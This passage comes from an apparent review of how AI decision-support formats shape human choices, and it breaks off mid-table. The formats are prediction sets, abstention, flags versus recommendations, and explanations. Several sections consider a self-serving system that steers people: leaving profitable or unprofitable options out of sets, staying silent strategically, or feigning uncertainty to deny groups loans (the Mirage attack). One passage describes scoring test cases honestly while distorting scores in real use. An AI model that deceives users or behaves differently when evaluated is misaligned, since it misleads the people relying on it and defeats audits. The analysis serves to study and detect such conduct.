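In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested whether people should be free to reject a set. They recruited 2,751 people online, who made 194,407 predictions about what 1,200 distorted photographs showed. There were 16 possible answers, such as dog, chair or aeroplane. In the strict version, people had to choose an answer from the set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and give a different answer.

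People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the AI's top answer was right 84.8% of the time. When given prediction sets, people were more accurate under the strict version than the lenient one at every competitive error rate. The advantage disappeared only at high error rates, where many sets were empty and both versions let people choose from all 16 answers.

Letting people choose answers outside the set can make them less accurate. If the sets for 95 of 100 photographs contain the right answer, choosing outside the set can help with at most five photographs. Someone who also does so on ten of the other 95 gets all ten wrong, and might have got most of them right by choosing from the set.

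The results fit this explanation. Under the lenient version, people sometimes found the right answer when the set had missed it, but more often they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. Some of those wrong answers came from within the set, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much accuracy people lost by choosing answers outside it.

A binding set also limits how accurate people can be, because they are always wrong when it leaves out the right answer. Their accuracy is

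$$\text{share of sets with the right answer} \times \text{share of those sets from which people choose it}.$$

Shortening the sets means fewer of them contain the right option, but people tend to choose it more often when it is there. If 95% of sets contain the right option and people choose it from 94% of those, they are right 89% of the time. Shorter sets might change the shares to 88% and 99%, which gives 87%. Longer sets might change them to 99% and 85%, which gives 84%.

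Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore developed a way to search for the best error rate. They assume that anyone who finds the right answer in a long set would also find it in a shorter set that still contains it, so each response provides information about many error rates. They could not test this assumption directly for individuals, but on average people did better with shorter sets that contained the right answer, except when the photographs were very easy.

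The strict version increased the AI's influence and improved decisions. As in Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan trial, the AI was more accurate than people working alone and had access to the same evidence. A doctor who can examine the patient in person may have better reasons to choose an option outside the set.

### Narrowing a series of actions

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, applied binding sets to a task in which each decision affects the next. In their study, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out the fire on one burning tile, and then the fire spread at random from the others.

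An AI trained to play the game scored each burning tile from 0 to 1. The system added a small random bonus to every score except the highest, then let the player choose only tiles within a set maximum gap of the best tile's score. A maximum gap of 0 left little or no choice beyond the tile the AI scored highest, and a gap of 1 allowed every burning tile.

With the best maximum gap, around 0.1, players scored 29.65% better than people who played alone and 2.31% better than the AI. The score was based on how many tiles caught fire, so the first figure appears to mean that players lost about 30% fewer tiles.

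The AI played much better than people did alone, so most of the gain came from its influence. The 2.31% shows that people could still improve on its choices when several tiles had similar scores. That figure may be slightly too high, because Straitouri and colleagues appear to have used the same games to find the best gap and to measure its benefit. They also did not test optional sets, so we can't tell from the study whether the restriction had to be mandatory.

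The set always included the tile the AI rated highest, but when it contained several tiles, players couldn't tell which one that was. Unlike a conformal set, an action set has no guarantee of how often it contains the best option.

### People who would have been right alone

Binding sets can raise average accuracy while making some decisions worse. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 76 of 100 patients correctly. With a binding set, the doctor correctly diagnoses 15 of the other 24 but misdiagnoses three of the original 76, so accuracy rises to 88%.

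*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines counterfactual harm as a case where a person who would have been right alone is wrong with the system's help. The measure does not offset these harms with benefits to other patients.

Nobody can observe the same doctor diagnosing the same patient both with and without help. Straitouri and colleagues get around this by again assuming that removing wrong answers from a set never makes someone miss the right one. A binding set can then cause harm only by leaving out an answer that the person would have given correctly:

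$$\text{harm rate} = P(\text{person is right alone, and the set leaves out the right answer}).$$

A hospital can estimate this rate before introducing the system by comparing diagnoses that doctors made alone against the sets the system would have given them. If *c* of *n* test cases show harm, the method accepts a cut-off only if (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most the chosen limit. With 99 test cases, a limit of 5% allows up to four cases of harm, and a limit of 1% allows none.

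Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on the same kind of distorted photographs, using five image models. Every setting that restricted people's choices caused some harm, and the settings with the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on harm. A designer must therefore decide how much average accuracy to give up to protect people who would have been right without the restriction.

The limit applies to the average, so harm could still fall mainly on one group of patients. The method also counts every mistake equally, and it relies on an assumption that nobody can check for individual decisions. A weaker, testable assumption gives only a range for the harm rate, and this range was often wide in the experiments.

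Another approach gives the person a say in what the set contains. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person proposes a set and the AI revises it, with an explicit limit on counterfactual harm. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends this to several rounds. With this approach, the AI is less likely to drop a doctor's correct diagnosis from the list, but proposing a set takes some of the time that a shortlist might save.

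### When the best set leaves out the likeliest answer

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, by De Toni, Okati and colleagues, shows with an example that conformal sets are not always best for human accuracy. In a medical version of their example, a patient has a 40% chance of eczema, a 35% chance of psoriasis and a 25% chance of ringworm. The doctor never confuses psoriasis with ringworm but often confuses either of them with eczema. The doctor's accuracy depends on which diagnoses the system allows.

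| Diagnoses allowed | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eczema | 40% |
| Eczema, psoriasis | 41% |
| Eczema, psoriasis, ringworm | 49% |
| Psoriasis, ringworm | 60% |

The best set leaves out eczema, the most likely diagnosis. With this set, the doctor is wrong whenever the patient has eczema and right in every other case. A standard conformal predictor can never produce this set, because it adds diagnoses in order of their scores, starting with eczema.

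The same example shows that a set can improve accuracy and still do a lot of harm. Working alone, the doctor would correctly diagnose eczema in about 13% of all cases, and the best set makes all of those diagnoses wrong. Overall accuracy still rises by 11 percentage points because the set corrects the doctor's diagnosis in another 24% of cases.

De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is computationally intractable in general, and that finding even a rough approximation can be intractable. They propose a faster method that uses data on which answers people tend to confuse. It builds candidate sets by repeatedly adding the answer that most improves the person's estimated accuracy, then keeps the best set it has found. The person's estimated accuracy with this set is never lower than with a standard conformal set.

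They tested the method on simulated people whose mistakes followed the pattern of real people's. On moderately distorted photographs, the simulated people were right 77.1% of the time on their own, 91.9% with the best conformal sets and 92.5% with the new method. On the most distorted photographs, the figures were 60.3%, 86.0% and 87.4%. The method used the exact model of human error that generated the simulated choices, an advantage it would lack in practice.

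### Exclusion as a veto

A dishonest system could use the same power to steer people. In De Toni and colleagues' example, leaving out eczema also raises the share of patients the doctor diagnoses with psoriasis from 34% to 55%. Developers who profit from psoriasis treatments would have a reason to build a system that leaves out eczema even when doing so makes diagnoses worse.

The simplest way to control a decision with a binding set is to list only one option. Requiring at least two options would not prevent such control. A lending program that favored its most profitable loan could list it beside an obviously unsuitable one. The officer would appear to have a choice, and the program would not have to recommend the loan.

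A conformal guarantee limits how often the right option is missing, but not which cases it is missing from. Suppose a program chooses sets of loans for 1,000 borrowers and may leave out the right loan for 10% of them. It could omit the right loan for the 100 borrowers from whom its developers would gain the most and still pass a check of its overall error rate.

A separate program could calculate the cut-off and build the sets, leaving the AI to supply only the scores. The guarantee would still hold if the AI distorted its scores in the same way on the test cases and in real use. But if the AI could recognise the test cases, it could score them honestly and distort its scores only in real use. A set that leaves out the most likely option would not prove that the system was dishonest, since De Toni and colleagues show that an honest system may have a good reason to leave it out.

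Optional sets weaken the veto, but perhaps not by much. People in Cresswell and colleagues' trial were free to ignore the set but chose from it at least 92% of the time. Optional sets also led to lower accuracy than binding ones in Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's study, where the system was honest. An organisation could keep the sets binding but show the full list of options in a random sample of cases, to check whether the sets leave out options that people would choose and that are costly to the developer.

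### How a person should reason from a set

Even an honest set leaves people to choose between its options. Hullman and colleagues point out that someone with no further information can use a calibrated probability to choose the action with the best expected result. A set does not show which options are more likely, so there is no single best way to use it.

In one of their examples, condition A has a prior probability of 1/2, B of 1/3 and C of 1/6. A system whose sets are right 95% of the time then shows the doctor a set that contains only B and C. Suppose the doctor can treat only one condition, and that failing to treat C is 1.5 times as bad as failing to treat B.

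| How the doctor uses the set | Chance of B | Chance of C | Condition treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps B twice as likely as C | 63% | 32% | B |
| Treats B and C as equally likely | 50% | 50% | C |
| Avoids the worst outcome | Not used | Not used | C |

The first method leaves a 5% chance that the patient has A, but that figure comes from wrongly applying an average to a particular set. A doctor who knew how often patients with this exact set had each condition could do better, but few doctors would have seen enough cases to know.

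People use sets in different ways. Hullman and colleagues describe an image-labelling study by Zhang and colleagues in which some participants formed their own view and then checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to decide which answers to consider. Some participants also seem to have taken a listed answer as evidence for similar answers that were not listed. In interviews by Lu and colleagues, clinicians described using sets to rule out dangerous conditions before treatment or to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

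Hullman and colleagues discuss a partial answer from Kiyani and colleagues, who prove that the best policy for someone who knows only the set and its error rate, and wants to protect against bad outcomes, is to choose the action whose worst result across the listed options is least bad. This policy could suit a doctor deciding whether a medicine is safe, but it would suit a lender less well, because a loan officer who saw both "will repay" and "will default" would always refuse the loan, even if repayment was very likely.

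With a binding set, people don't have to decide whether to trust the list, but they still have to decide how to choose from it. They may not need a perfect method to benefit. Participants in Cresswell and colleagues' trial became more accurate without instructions on how to reason from a set. In medicine, where regulators have also shown a preference for lists of options, Google has developed a tool that suggests possible skin conditions from photographs and patient histories. Straitouri and colleagues cite a study by Jain and colleagues in which the tool improved doctors' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

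## Withholding an answer

A prediction set usually grows longer when a system is unsure. A simpler design gives no answer in those cases and leaves the decision to the person. This prevents people from seeing some bad advice, but they still decide differently than they would have without an AI. In one experiment, a notice that the AI had abstained made people more accurate. In another, doctors and nurses who saw such a notice left more conditions untreated than when they worked alone.

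### How selective prediction works

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a cut-off. Researchers look at its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and at its error rate on those cases. If *c* is the system's confidence and τ is the cut-off, then

$$\text{coverage} = P(c \ge \tau) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{error rate} = P(\text{wrong} \mid c \ge \tau).$$

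Suppose a lending program answers "yes" or "no" with calibrated confidence. Out of 1,000 applications, it has 95% confidence in 400 answers, 85% in 300, 70% in 200 and 55% in 100. The last column of the table assumes the loan officer follows every answer the program gives and decides 75% of the other applications correctly.

| Cut-off | Coverage | Error rate on answered applications | Error rate on all applications |
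|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.0% | 17% |
| 60% | 90% | 13.9% | 15% |
| 80% | 70% | 9.3% | 14% |
| 90% | 40% | 5.0% | 17% |

A higher cut-off makes the remaining answers more reliable, but past a certain point the decisions as a whole get worse. Moving the cut-off from 80% to 90% removes 300 answers that are right 85% of the time and replaces them with the judgement of an officer who is right 75% of the time. The method also depends on how well confidence tracks accuracy. If the program were equally likely to be wrong at every level of confidence, a higher cut-off would reduce the number of answers without making them more accurate.

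Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, applied the method to photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal. Their AI scored each photograph from 0 to 1 and passed it to a person if the score fell within a middle band. The researchers searched for the band with the highest expected accuracy at an acceptable workload, and chose one covering about 1% of photographs. The AI was right on 97.8% of the photographs it classified itself and on only 57.7% of those it passed on. They estimated that this would cut human work from about 300 hours a month to three.

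Estimates like these usually come from simulations. Researchers collect people's unaided answers and assume that people would give the same answers after an AI abstained, as in the last column of the table. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* and found that it does not fully hold.

### Three ways to withhold advice

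A system can display a message when it abstains, such as "no advice available". The officer then knows that the program has processed the application without giving advice.

A program can also withhold an answer without saying so. An officer checking payslips then sees an empty space and cannot tell whether the program found nothing wrong, reached no clear result or never ran. Suppose 2% of payslips are forged, and the program flags 90% of the forged ones and none of the genuine ones. When no warning appears, the chance of forgery is about 0.2% if the program checked the payslip, but still 2% if it skipped it.

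Alternatively, a system can give advice only when it predicts that the advice will help this particular user. That depends on what the user would decide without advice, as well as on the system's confidence. An answer given with 95% confidence adds little if the officer has already reached it, while one given with 60% confidence could still help an officer who would otherwise be guessing.

### When the AI announces that it has deferred

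Bondi and colleagues compared telling people that an AI had withheld its answer with telling them nothing. They asked 198 people to look for animals in 80 photographs for which the AI had deferred to human judgment, chosen so that the AI's predictions were right for exactly half. With each photograph, people saw a notice that the AI had deferred, its prediction, both, or neither.

People judging whether a photograph contained an animal were right 61.9% of the time when they saw only a notice that the AI had abstained, and 58.4% of the time when they saw no message. The notice contained no information about the correct answer, but Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took it as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. Showing the AI's doubtful prediction lowered accuracy on average. When the prediction was wrong and appeared without a notice, people were right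 only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In this task, withholding the answer reduced the AI's influence and improved decisions, and announcing the abstention improved them further.

The benefit was less clear when an AI withheld only part of its answer. Jabbour and colleagues recruited 259 US clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI that scored all three conditions. For one group, the AI replaced its doubtful scores with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so the AI hid all of its wrong predictions and only a few correct ones, a better selection than a real system could make.

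The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was doubtful.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated a condition the patient did not have | Left a condition untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's doubtful predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A notice that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions almost eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments, but not the extra missed treatments. Overall accuracy partly recovered, and the remaining seven-point gap from working alone could be due to chance. The cases without AI always came first, so the order may also have had some effect.

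Jabbour and colleagues think that clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition. Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not mean this, so a written explanation may not be enough to prevent the mistake. Alternatively, the scores still on the screen may have drawn clinicians' attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, although the study was too small to test this difference properly.

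### Advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that uses a person's own answer to decide whether to advise them. They trained it on 6,250 predictions about whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, to identify when a risk algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person. Then 1,096 people each estimated the risk for 50 defendants.

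The accuracy score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, so perfect predictions would score 1. A higher weight of advice means people moved further towards the algorithm's estimate.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Accuracy score | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| When the system expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.81 |
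| Whenever it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 0.79 |

The system gave advice in 37% of cases, and its choice to give advice or withhold it was correct 74% of the time. Each piece of advice had far more influence than when the system always gave advice, and predictions improved slightly. Withholding advice at random did worse than always giving it, so the improvement depended on choosing the right cases.

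The system also changed which mistakes people made. Noti and Chen counted a risk estimate above 30% as "high risk". By that standard, people who received selective advice wrongly classed 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% for people who received constant advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

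Constant advice affected even the estimates people made before seeing it. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped choosing zero themselves. People without advice chose zero in 10.5% of cases and were more accurate than usual when they did. People who received selective advice continued to choose zero.

Silence can be a form of advice in such a system, because it implies that the person's own answer is probably good enough. The experiment did not test how people respond to that implied advice, since participants could not revise their estimates when the system stayed silent.

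### Whether rarer advice carries more weight

When advice was shown at random, people followed it more closely if they happened to see it less often. Noti and Chen call this a "scarcity effect". The advice was no better when it was rare, so the extra weight people gave it was unjustified. If the effect is general, a self-serving system could become more persuasive by giving advice less often.

More recent experiments suggest that the effect depends on the user. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. In one group, the AI withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions, although people had read that it would advise when its input was likely to help. In the other group, it always advised. Everyone received advice of the same quality on the last two decisions.

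Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, those who had seen the AI abstain accepted this later advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% of those who had always received advice. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% with abstention and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also gave more correct final answers. But accepting advice more often could only help here because the AI's advice was always sound, and it would do harm if the advice were wrong or self-serving.

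Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that abstention raised the experts' confidence in the AI, which it should have done if they valued scarce advice more. They instead favour the explanation that constant advice tires people who would rather trust their own judgement. Experts who had experienced abstention did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of acceptance, far less than the 15-point gap.

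In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), by Nahar, Lee and colleagues, people rated a chatbot's answers as equally accurate whether or not it sometimes refused to answer. The 599 participants saw 18 questions with a mix of true and false answers and, for most groups, two or four refusals.

Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study also preferred a false answer to a refusal, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. On a five-point scale, satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2. A short explanation, such as that the chatbot had found conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made no clear difference when they were frequent. The study measured opinions, not decisions, but its results suggest that training chatbots on user ratings could reward a confident guess over an honest refusal.

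### When "unsure" changes what people believe

An AI can also respond to a question by saying that it does not know. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects belief in news. They showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans, and asked some whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. Some participants also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT.

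| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

ChatGPT's fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by about 13 percentage points. Belief in the two false headlines it marked "unsure" rose by 9 points, and willingness to share them rose by 10. Human-written fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points.

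Believing a headline more after an "unsure" verdict could be rational for someone who knew ChatGPT's record. Since 13 of the 15 headlines with this verdict were true, that person should have raised their estimate that such a headline was true from 50% to 87%. But participants did not know the record, and the verdict increased their belief only in the two false headlines, with hardly any change for the 13 true ones.

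Two headlines are too few to establish how people generally respond to "unsure". The wording may also have affected their responses, because these replies often started with "It is possible that". DeVerna told PsyPost that the version of ChatGPT in the study was outdated and that other models might produce different results. A model that could check recent news would probably be unsure about different headlines, so the same verdict would mean something different.

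### Steering by choosing when to be silent

Letting a system abstain gives it one more message to send. A yes-or-no program that can also stay silent, for example, has three messages instead of two. If the program controls when it stays silent, it can use silence to mislead people without making a false statement.

Suppose a program scores loan applicants by their chance of repaying. These chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the loan officer should approve anyone above 40%. The program's developer wants more loans, so the program shows the correct score for applicants above 40% and nothing for the rest. Applicants without a score have an average chance of 20%, and an officer who knew the rule would refuse them. But an officer who assumes that a missing score means an average applicant estimates a 50% chance and approves. Withholding scores then increases the program's influence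 and makes the decisions worse.

Knowing the rule no longer helps if the program also has honest reasons for silence. Suppose it has no data on half of all applicants, whose average chance is 50%, and hides the scores of weak applicants in the other half. Out of 100 applicants, it is silent about 50 for lack of data and about 20 because it is hiding a low score. Their combined average is

$$\frac{50 \times 50\% + 20 \times 20\%}{70} \approx 41\%.$$

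This is just above 40%, so even an officer who reasons perfectly approves all 70. If the program had to label "no data" and "score withheld" separately, and someone checked that the labels were true, the officer could refuse the 20 weak applicants.

A lender could also deny people a service by having its model withhold answers. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes an attack called Mirage, in which a lender trains its model to be artificially uncertain about a group of applicants it wants to avoid. The model then abstains on those applicants, which makes the discrimination look like caution. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes that the attack aims to keep the model's underlying answers correct, so checking accuracy alone could miss it.

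An auditor can look for the attack by comparing confidence with accuracy. If a model reports 55% confidence for a group of applicants but would be correct for 90% of them, its uncertainty is suspicious. *Confidential Guardian* uses cryptographic proofs to let an auditor make this comparison on the lender's actual model without seeing how the model works. The auditor still needs test cases from the group the lender wants to avoid.

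### Assistants that hold back political opinions

Developers of AI assistants also use abstention as a general policy. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In a passage quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to lean towards balanced information on political questions and generally avoid unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. Under Anthropic's published character guidelines, Claude should discuss different perspectives on subjects including abortion, gun control and immigration without taking sides.

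OpenAI publishes similar guidance in its Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in an early 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised. Those rules told models to assume an objective point of view and not to help with targeted political manipulation, but no topic was off limits in itself.

The main argument for withholding an answer is scale. A colleague with strong political opinions influences a few people, and other colleagues may pull them in other directions. If a single AI assistant moved one in every 200 of 100 million voters the same way, it would shift half a million votes.

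An assistant that gives no opinion still chooses which facts to mention, in what order and in what words. Epstein and Robertson's experiments showed that the order of search results could shift undecided voters' preferences, even though the search engine expressed no opinion. A slanted summary might do the same, and people who believe the assistant is neutral may be less likely to notice the slant.

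*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that OpenAI's tests for political bias check whether ChatGPT covers issues one-sidedly, amplifies a user's emotional language, or acts as if it had political opinions of its own. These tests don't measure whether ChatGPT's answers change its readers' views. A direct test of reticence would randomly assign people to an assistant that gives its opinion, one that withholds it, or no assistant, and compare their views before and after, as Akbulut and colleagues did in their study of manipulation. Without such evidence, it is unclear how much reticence reduces an assistant's influence.

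Withholding answers also requires someone to decide which questions are contested. If an assistant says that the climate is warming but gives no view on abortion, users may conclude that the first question is settled and the second is not. A developer could therefore create doubt about a settled question by treating it as contested, without having the assistant say anything false.

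## Recommendations, reasons and conversation

An AI can limit its answer by reporting a risk without recommending an action, recommending an action without giving reasons, or sending one fixed message instead of holding a conversation. In experiments, people followed a biased AI much less when it only flagged a risk than when it recommended an action. Leaving out the reasons made no clear difference to how many people followed moral advice. A fixed message changed political opinions about a third less than a conversation did.

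### Flags and recommendations

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, compared two ways of giving the same advice. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 lay people, who each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

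The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Some participants received no advice. Others got it from an unbiased language model, or from one that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

The advice was either a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or a flag that read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". If the model selected medical help, participants in the recommendation groups saw a recommendation to send it, and those in the flag groups saw no flag.

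The table shows how the man's race and religion affected the odds that participants called the police. A value of 1 means no effect, and a value above 1 means participants called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men.

| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased AI, recommendation | Biased AI, flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American or Caucasian | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
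| Clinicians, Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Lay people, African-American or Caucasian | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Lay people, Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the values for recommendations differ from 1 by more than chance could easily explain. At a value of 1.54, clinicians who called the police for 30% of Caucasian men would call them for about 40% of African-American men in the same situations.

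Both forms of advice had only two possible messages, and under the instructions, a flag for violence had the same practical meaning as a recommendation to call the police. A perfect reasoner would therefore have responded to both in the same way. The flags reduced undue influence because they were a different kind of message, not because they carried fewer bits. It may also have mattered that the AI was less prominent in the flag groups, where participants saw nothing when the model favoured medical help.

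Adam and colleagues also measured how closely people followed the AI. When the biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.8 times as high, and lay people's were 3.8 times as high. The model's flags had no detectable effect on either group. This evidence is stronger than the evidence on race and religion, where the margins of error for flags and recommendations overlap in three of the four comparisons.

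The unbiased model also had less influence when it gave flags instead of recommendations. Its recommendations multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.7, while its flags multiplied them by 1.6. Among lay people, its recommendations multiplied the odds by 2.9, and its flags had no clear effect. The experiment didn't measure which calls needed the police, so it can't show whether decisions became more accurate. If a model's advice is good, switching from recommendations to flags could lead people to rely on it too little.

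Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags but not the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged violence so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. Nadis (2022) reports in *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* that participants did not know a model might be biased. Adam told Nadis that a description leaves people room for their own interpretation, while an instruction leaves little room for doubt. People may also find a flag easier to disregard because there is no explicit recommendation to overrule.

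A description can still favour one course of action. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper, points out that descriptive systems may have built-in biases towards goals the user does not share. In the crisis-line experiment, for example, the system flagged the risk that the man would become violent, but not the risk that the police would hurt him. A self-serving lending program could mention an applicant's steady salary and leave out the missed payments, without recommending a loan.

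### Status and command displays in aircraft

Aviation researchers had already compared descriptions with instructions. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated landing approaches, most with ice on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond.

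Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, give more detail about the experiment. The displays were right 70% of the time. Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with an aid that gave accurate information, and 89% with an aid that gave wrong information.

These figures suggest that an aid with this level of reliability did more harm than good. If the rates applied to all approaches with ice, pilots with an aid would have stalled in about 39% of them:

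$$0.7 \times 18\% + 0.3 \times 89\% \approx 39\%.$$

The aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time just to match the pilots who flew without one.

Wrong information harmed performance more on the command display than on the status display, and more when the type of icing was unfamiliar. With only nine pilots for each display, the size of the difference is uncertain. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless an aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for emergencies such as a stall, when a pilot may need to act immediately even at the risk of doing the wrong thing.

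A later meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation generally improved performance while the system worked, but left people less able to cope when it failed. This harm was most likely to appear when systems went from analysing information to choosing an action, roughly the difference between a status display and a command display.

However, the meta-analysis measured what happened when the automation broke down and people had to do the task themselves. Someone who receives wrong advice has to notice that it is wrong instead. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that researchers can use such data to predict how people will perform in complex workplaces.

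### Explanations and over-reliance

Another way to shorten advice is to leave out the reasons. The usual objection is that reasons help people catch errors. A loan officer who sees "approve, because of a steady salary" rather than just "approve" has a claim to check against the payslips.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this argument on three tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. For the law school questions, it was a short written argument.

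People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations added no clear benefit. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw an explanation. Explanations written by a person did not clearly improve accuracy either.

On beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations therefore increased the AI's influence in both cases, and the two effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out.

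Whether such an exchange improves decisions depends on how often the AI is right. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *g* the improvement in people's accuracy when it is right, and *h* the loss when it is wrong. The explanation helps overall if

$$a \times g > (1-a) \times h.$$

If an AI is right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point when it is right offsets a loss of about five points when it is wrong. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the same gain offsets a loss of just 1.5 points.

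This may explain why earlier studies found that explanations helped. In the studies that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people working alone correctly identified 51.1% of hotel reviews as fake or genuine. The AI identified 87.0% correctly, and people with its help identified 74.6%. Almost anything that made those people follow the AI more would have improved their decisions. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan trial, yes-or-no answers helped for the same reason, even though they gave people less information.

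### When reasons help people catch errors

Book reviews were the exception in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its answer and confidence. Most people could classify these reviews correctly without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. The number of possible answers and other features of the tasks may also have contributed.

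The evidence therefore supports giving reasons mainly when people can check them against something in front of them and would rarely make the AI's mistakes themselves. A loan officer could check a claim about an applicant's salary this way, but would find it harder to judge a claim that applicants in a certain trade usually repay. When both conditions hold, withholding reasons removes a useful safeguard, which is one drawback of coarse output.

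To prevent over-reliance, Bansal and colleagues showed people evidence for both possible answers when the AI had low confidence. For example, they highlighted both the most positive and the most negative parts of a review. People then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. They may have become more suspicious of the AI's answer without knowing which answer was right.

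Written arguments can also persuade people to give up correct answers. In *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (2024), Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek describe a quiz in which players could see hints written by a language model. Players knew that some hints might mislead them, but they still chose the suggested answer in 33% of cases where the hint argued for a wrong one. Some hints appeared after a player had answered, and about 17% of players whose first answer was correct switched to a wrong answer that the AI suggested.

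Players who had seen a larger share of truthful hints were worse at spotting misleading ones. A self-serving system could exploit this by giving good reasons for most of its advice and bad ones only for decisions that matter to it. Wilczyński and colleagues did not test hints without arguments, so their results do not show whether the reasons made misleading hints more persuasive or easier to recognise.

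### Moral advice without an argument

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) compared advice that included an argument with the same advice without one. They asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Before answering, each person read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an unnamed moral advisor. For half the groups, they kept only the sentence with the recommendation.

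The analysis covered 1,269 people who correctly remembered what the advice was and who had given it. The table shows the share who then said pushing the stranger was right.

| Source and form of the advice | Advice in favour | Advice against | Difference |
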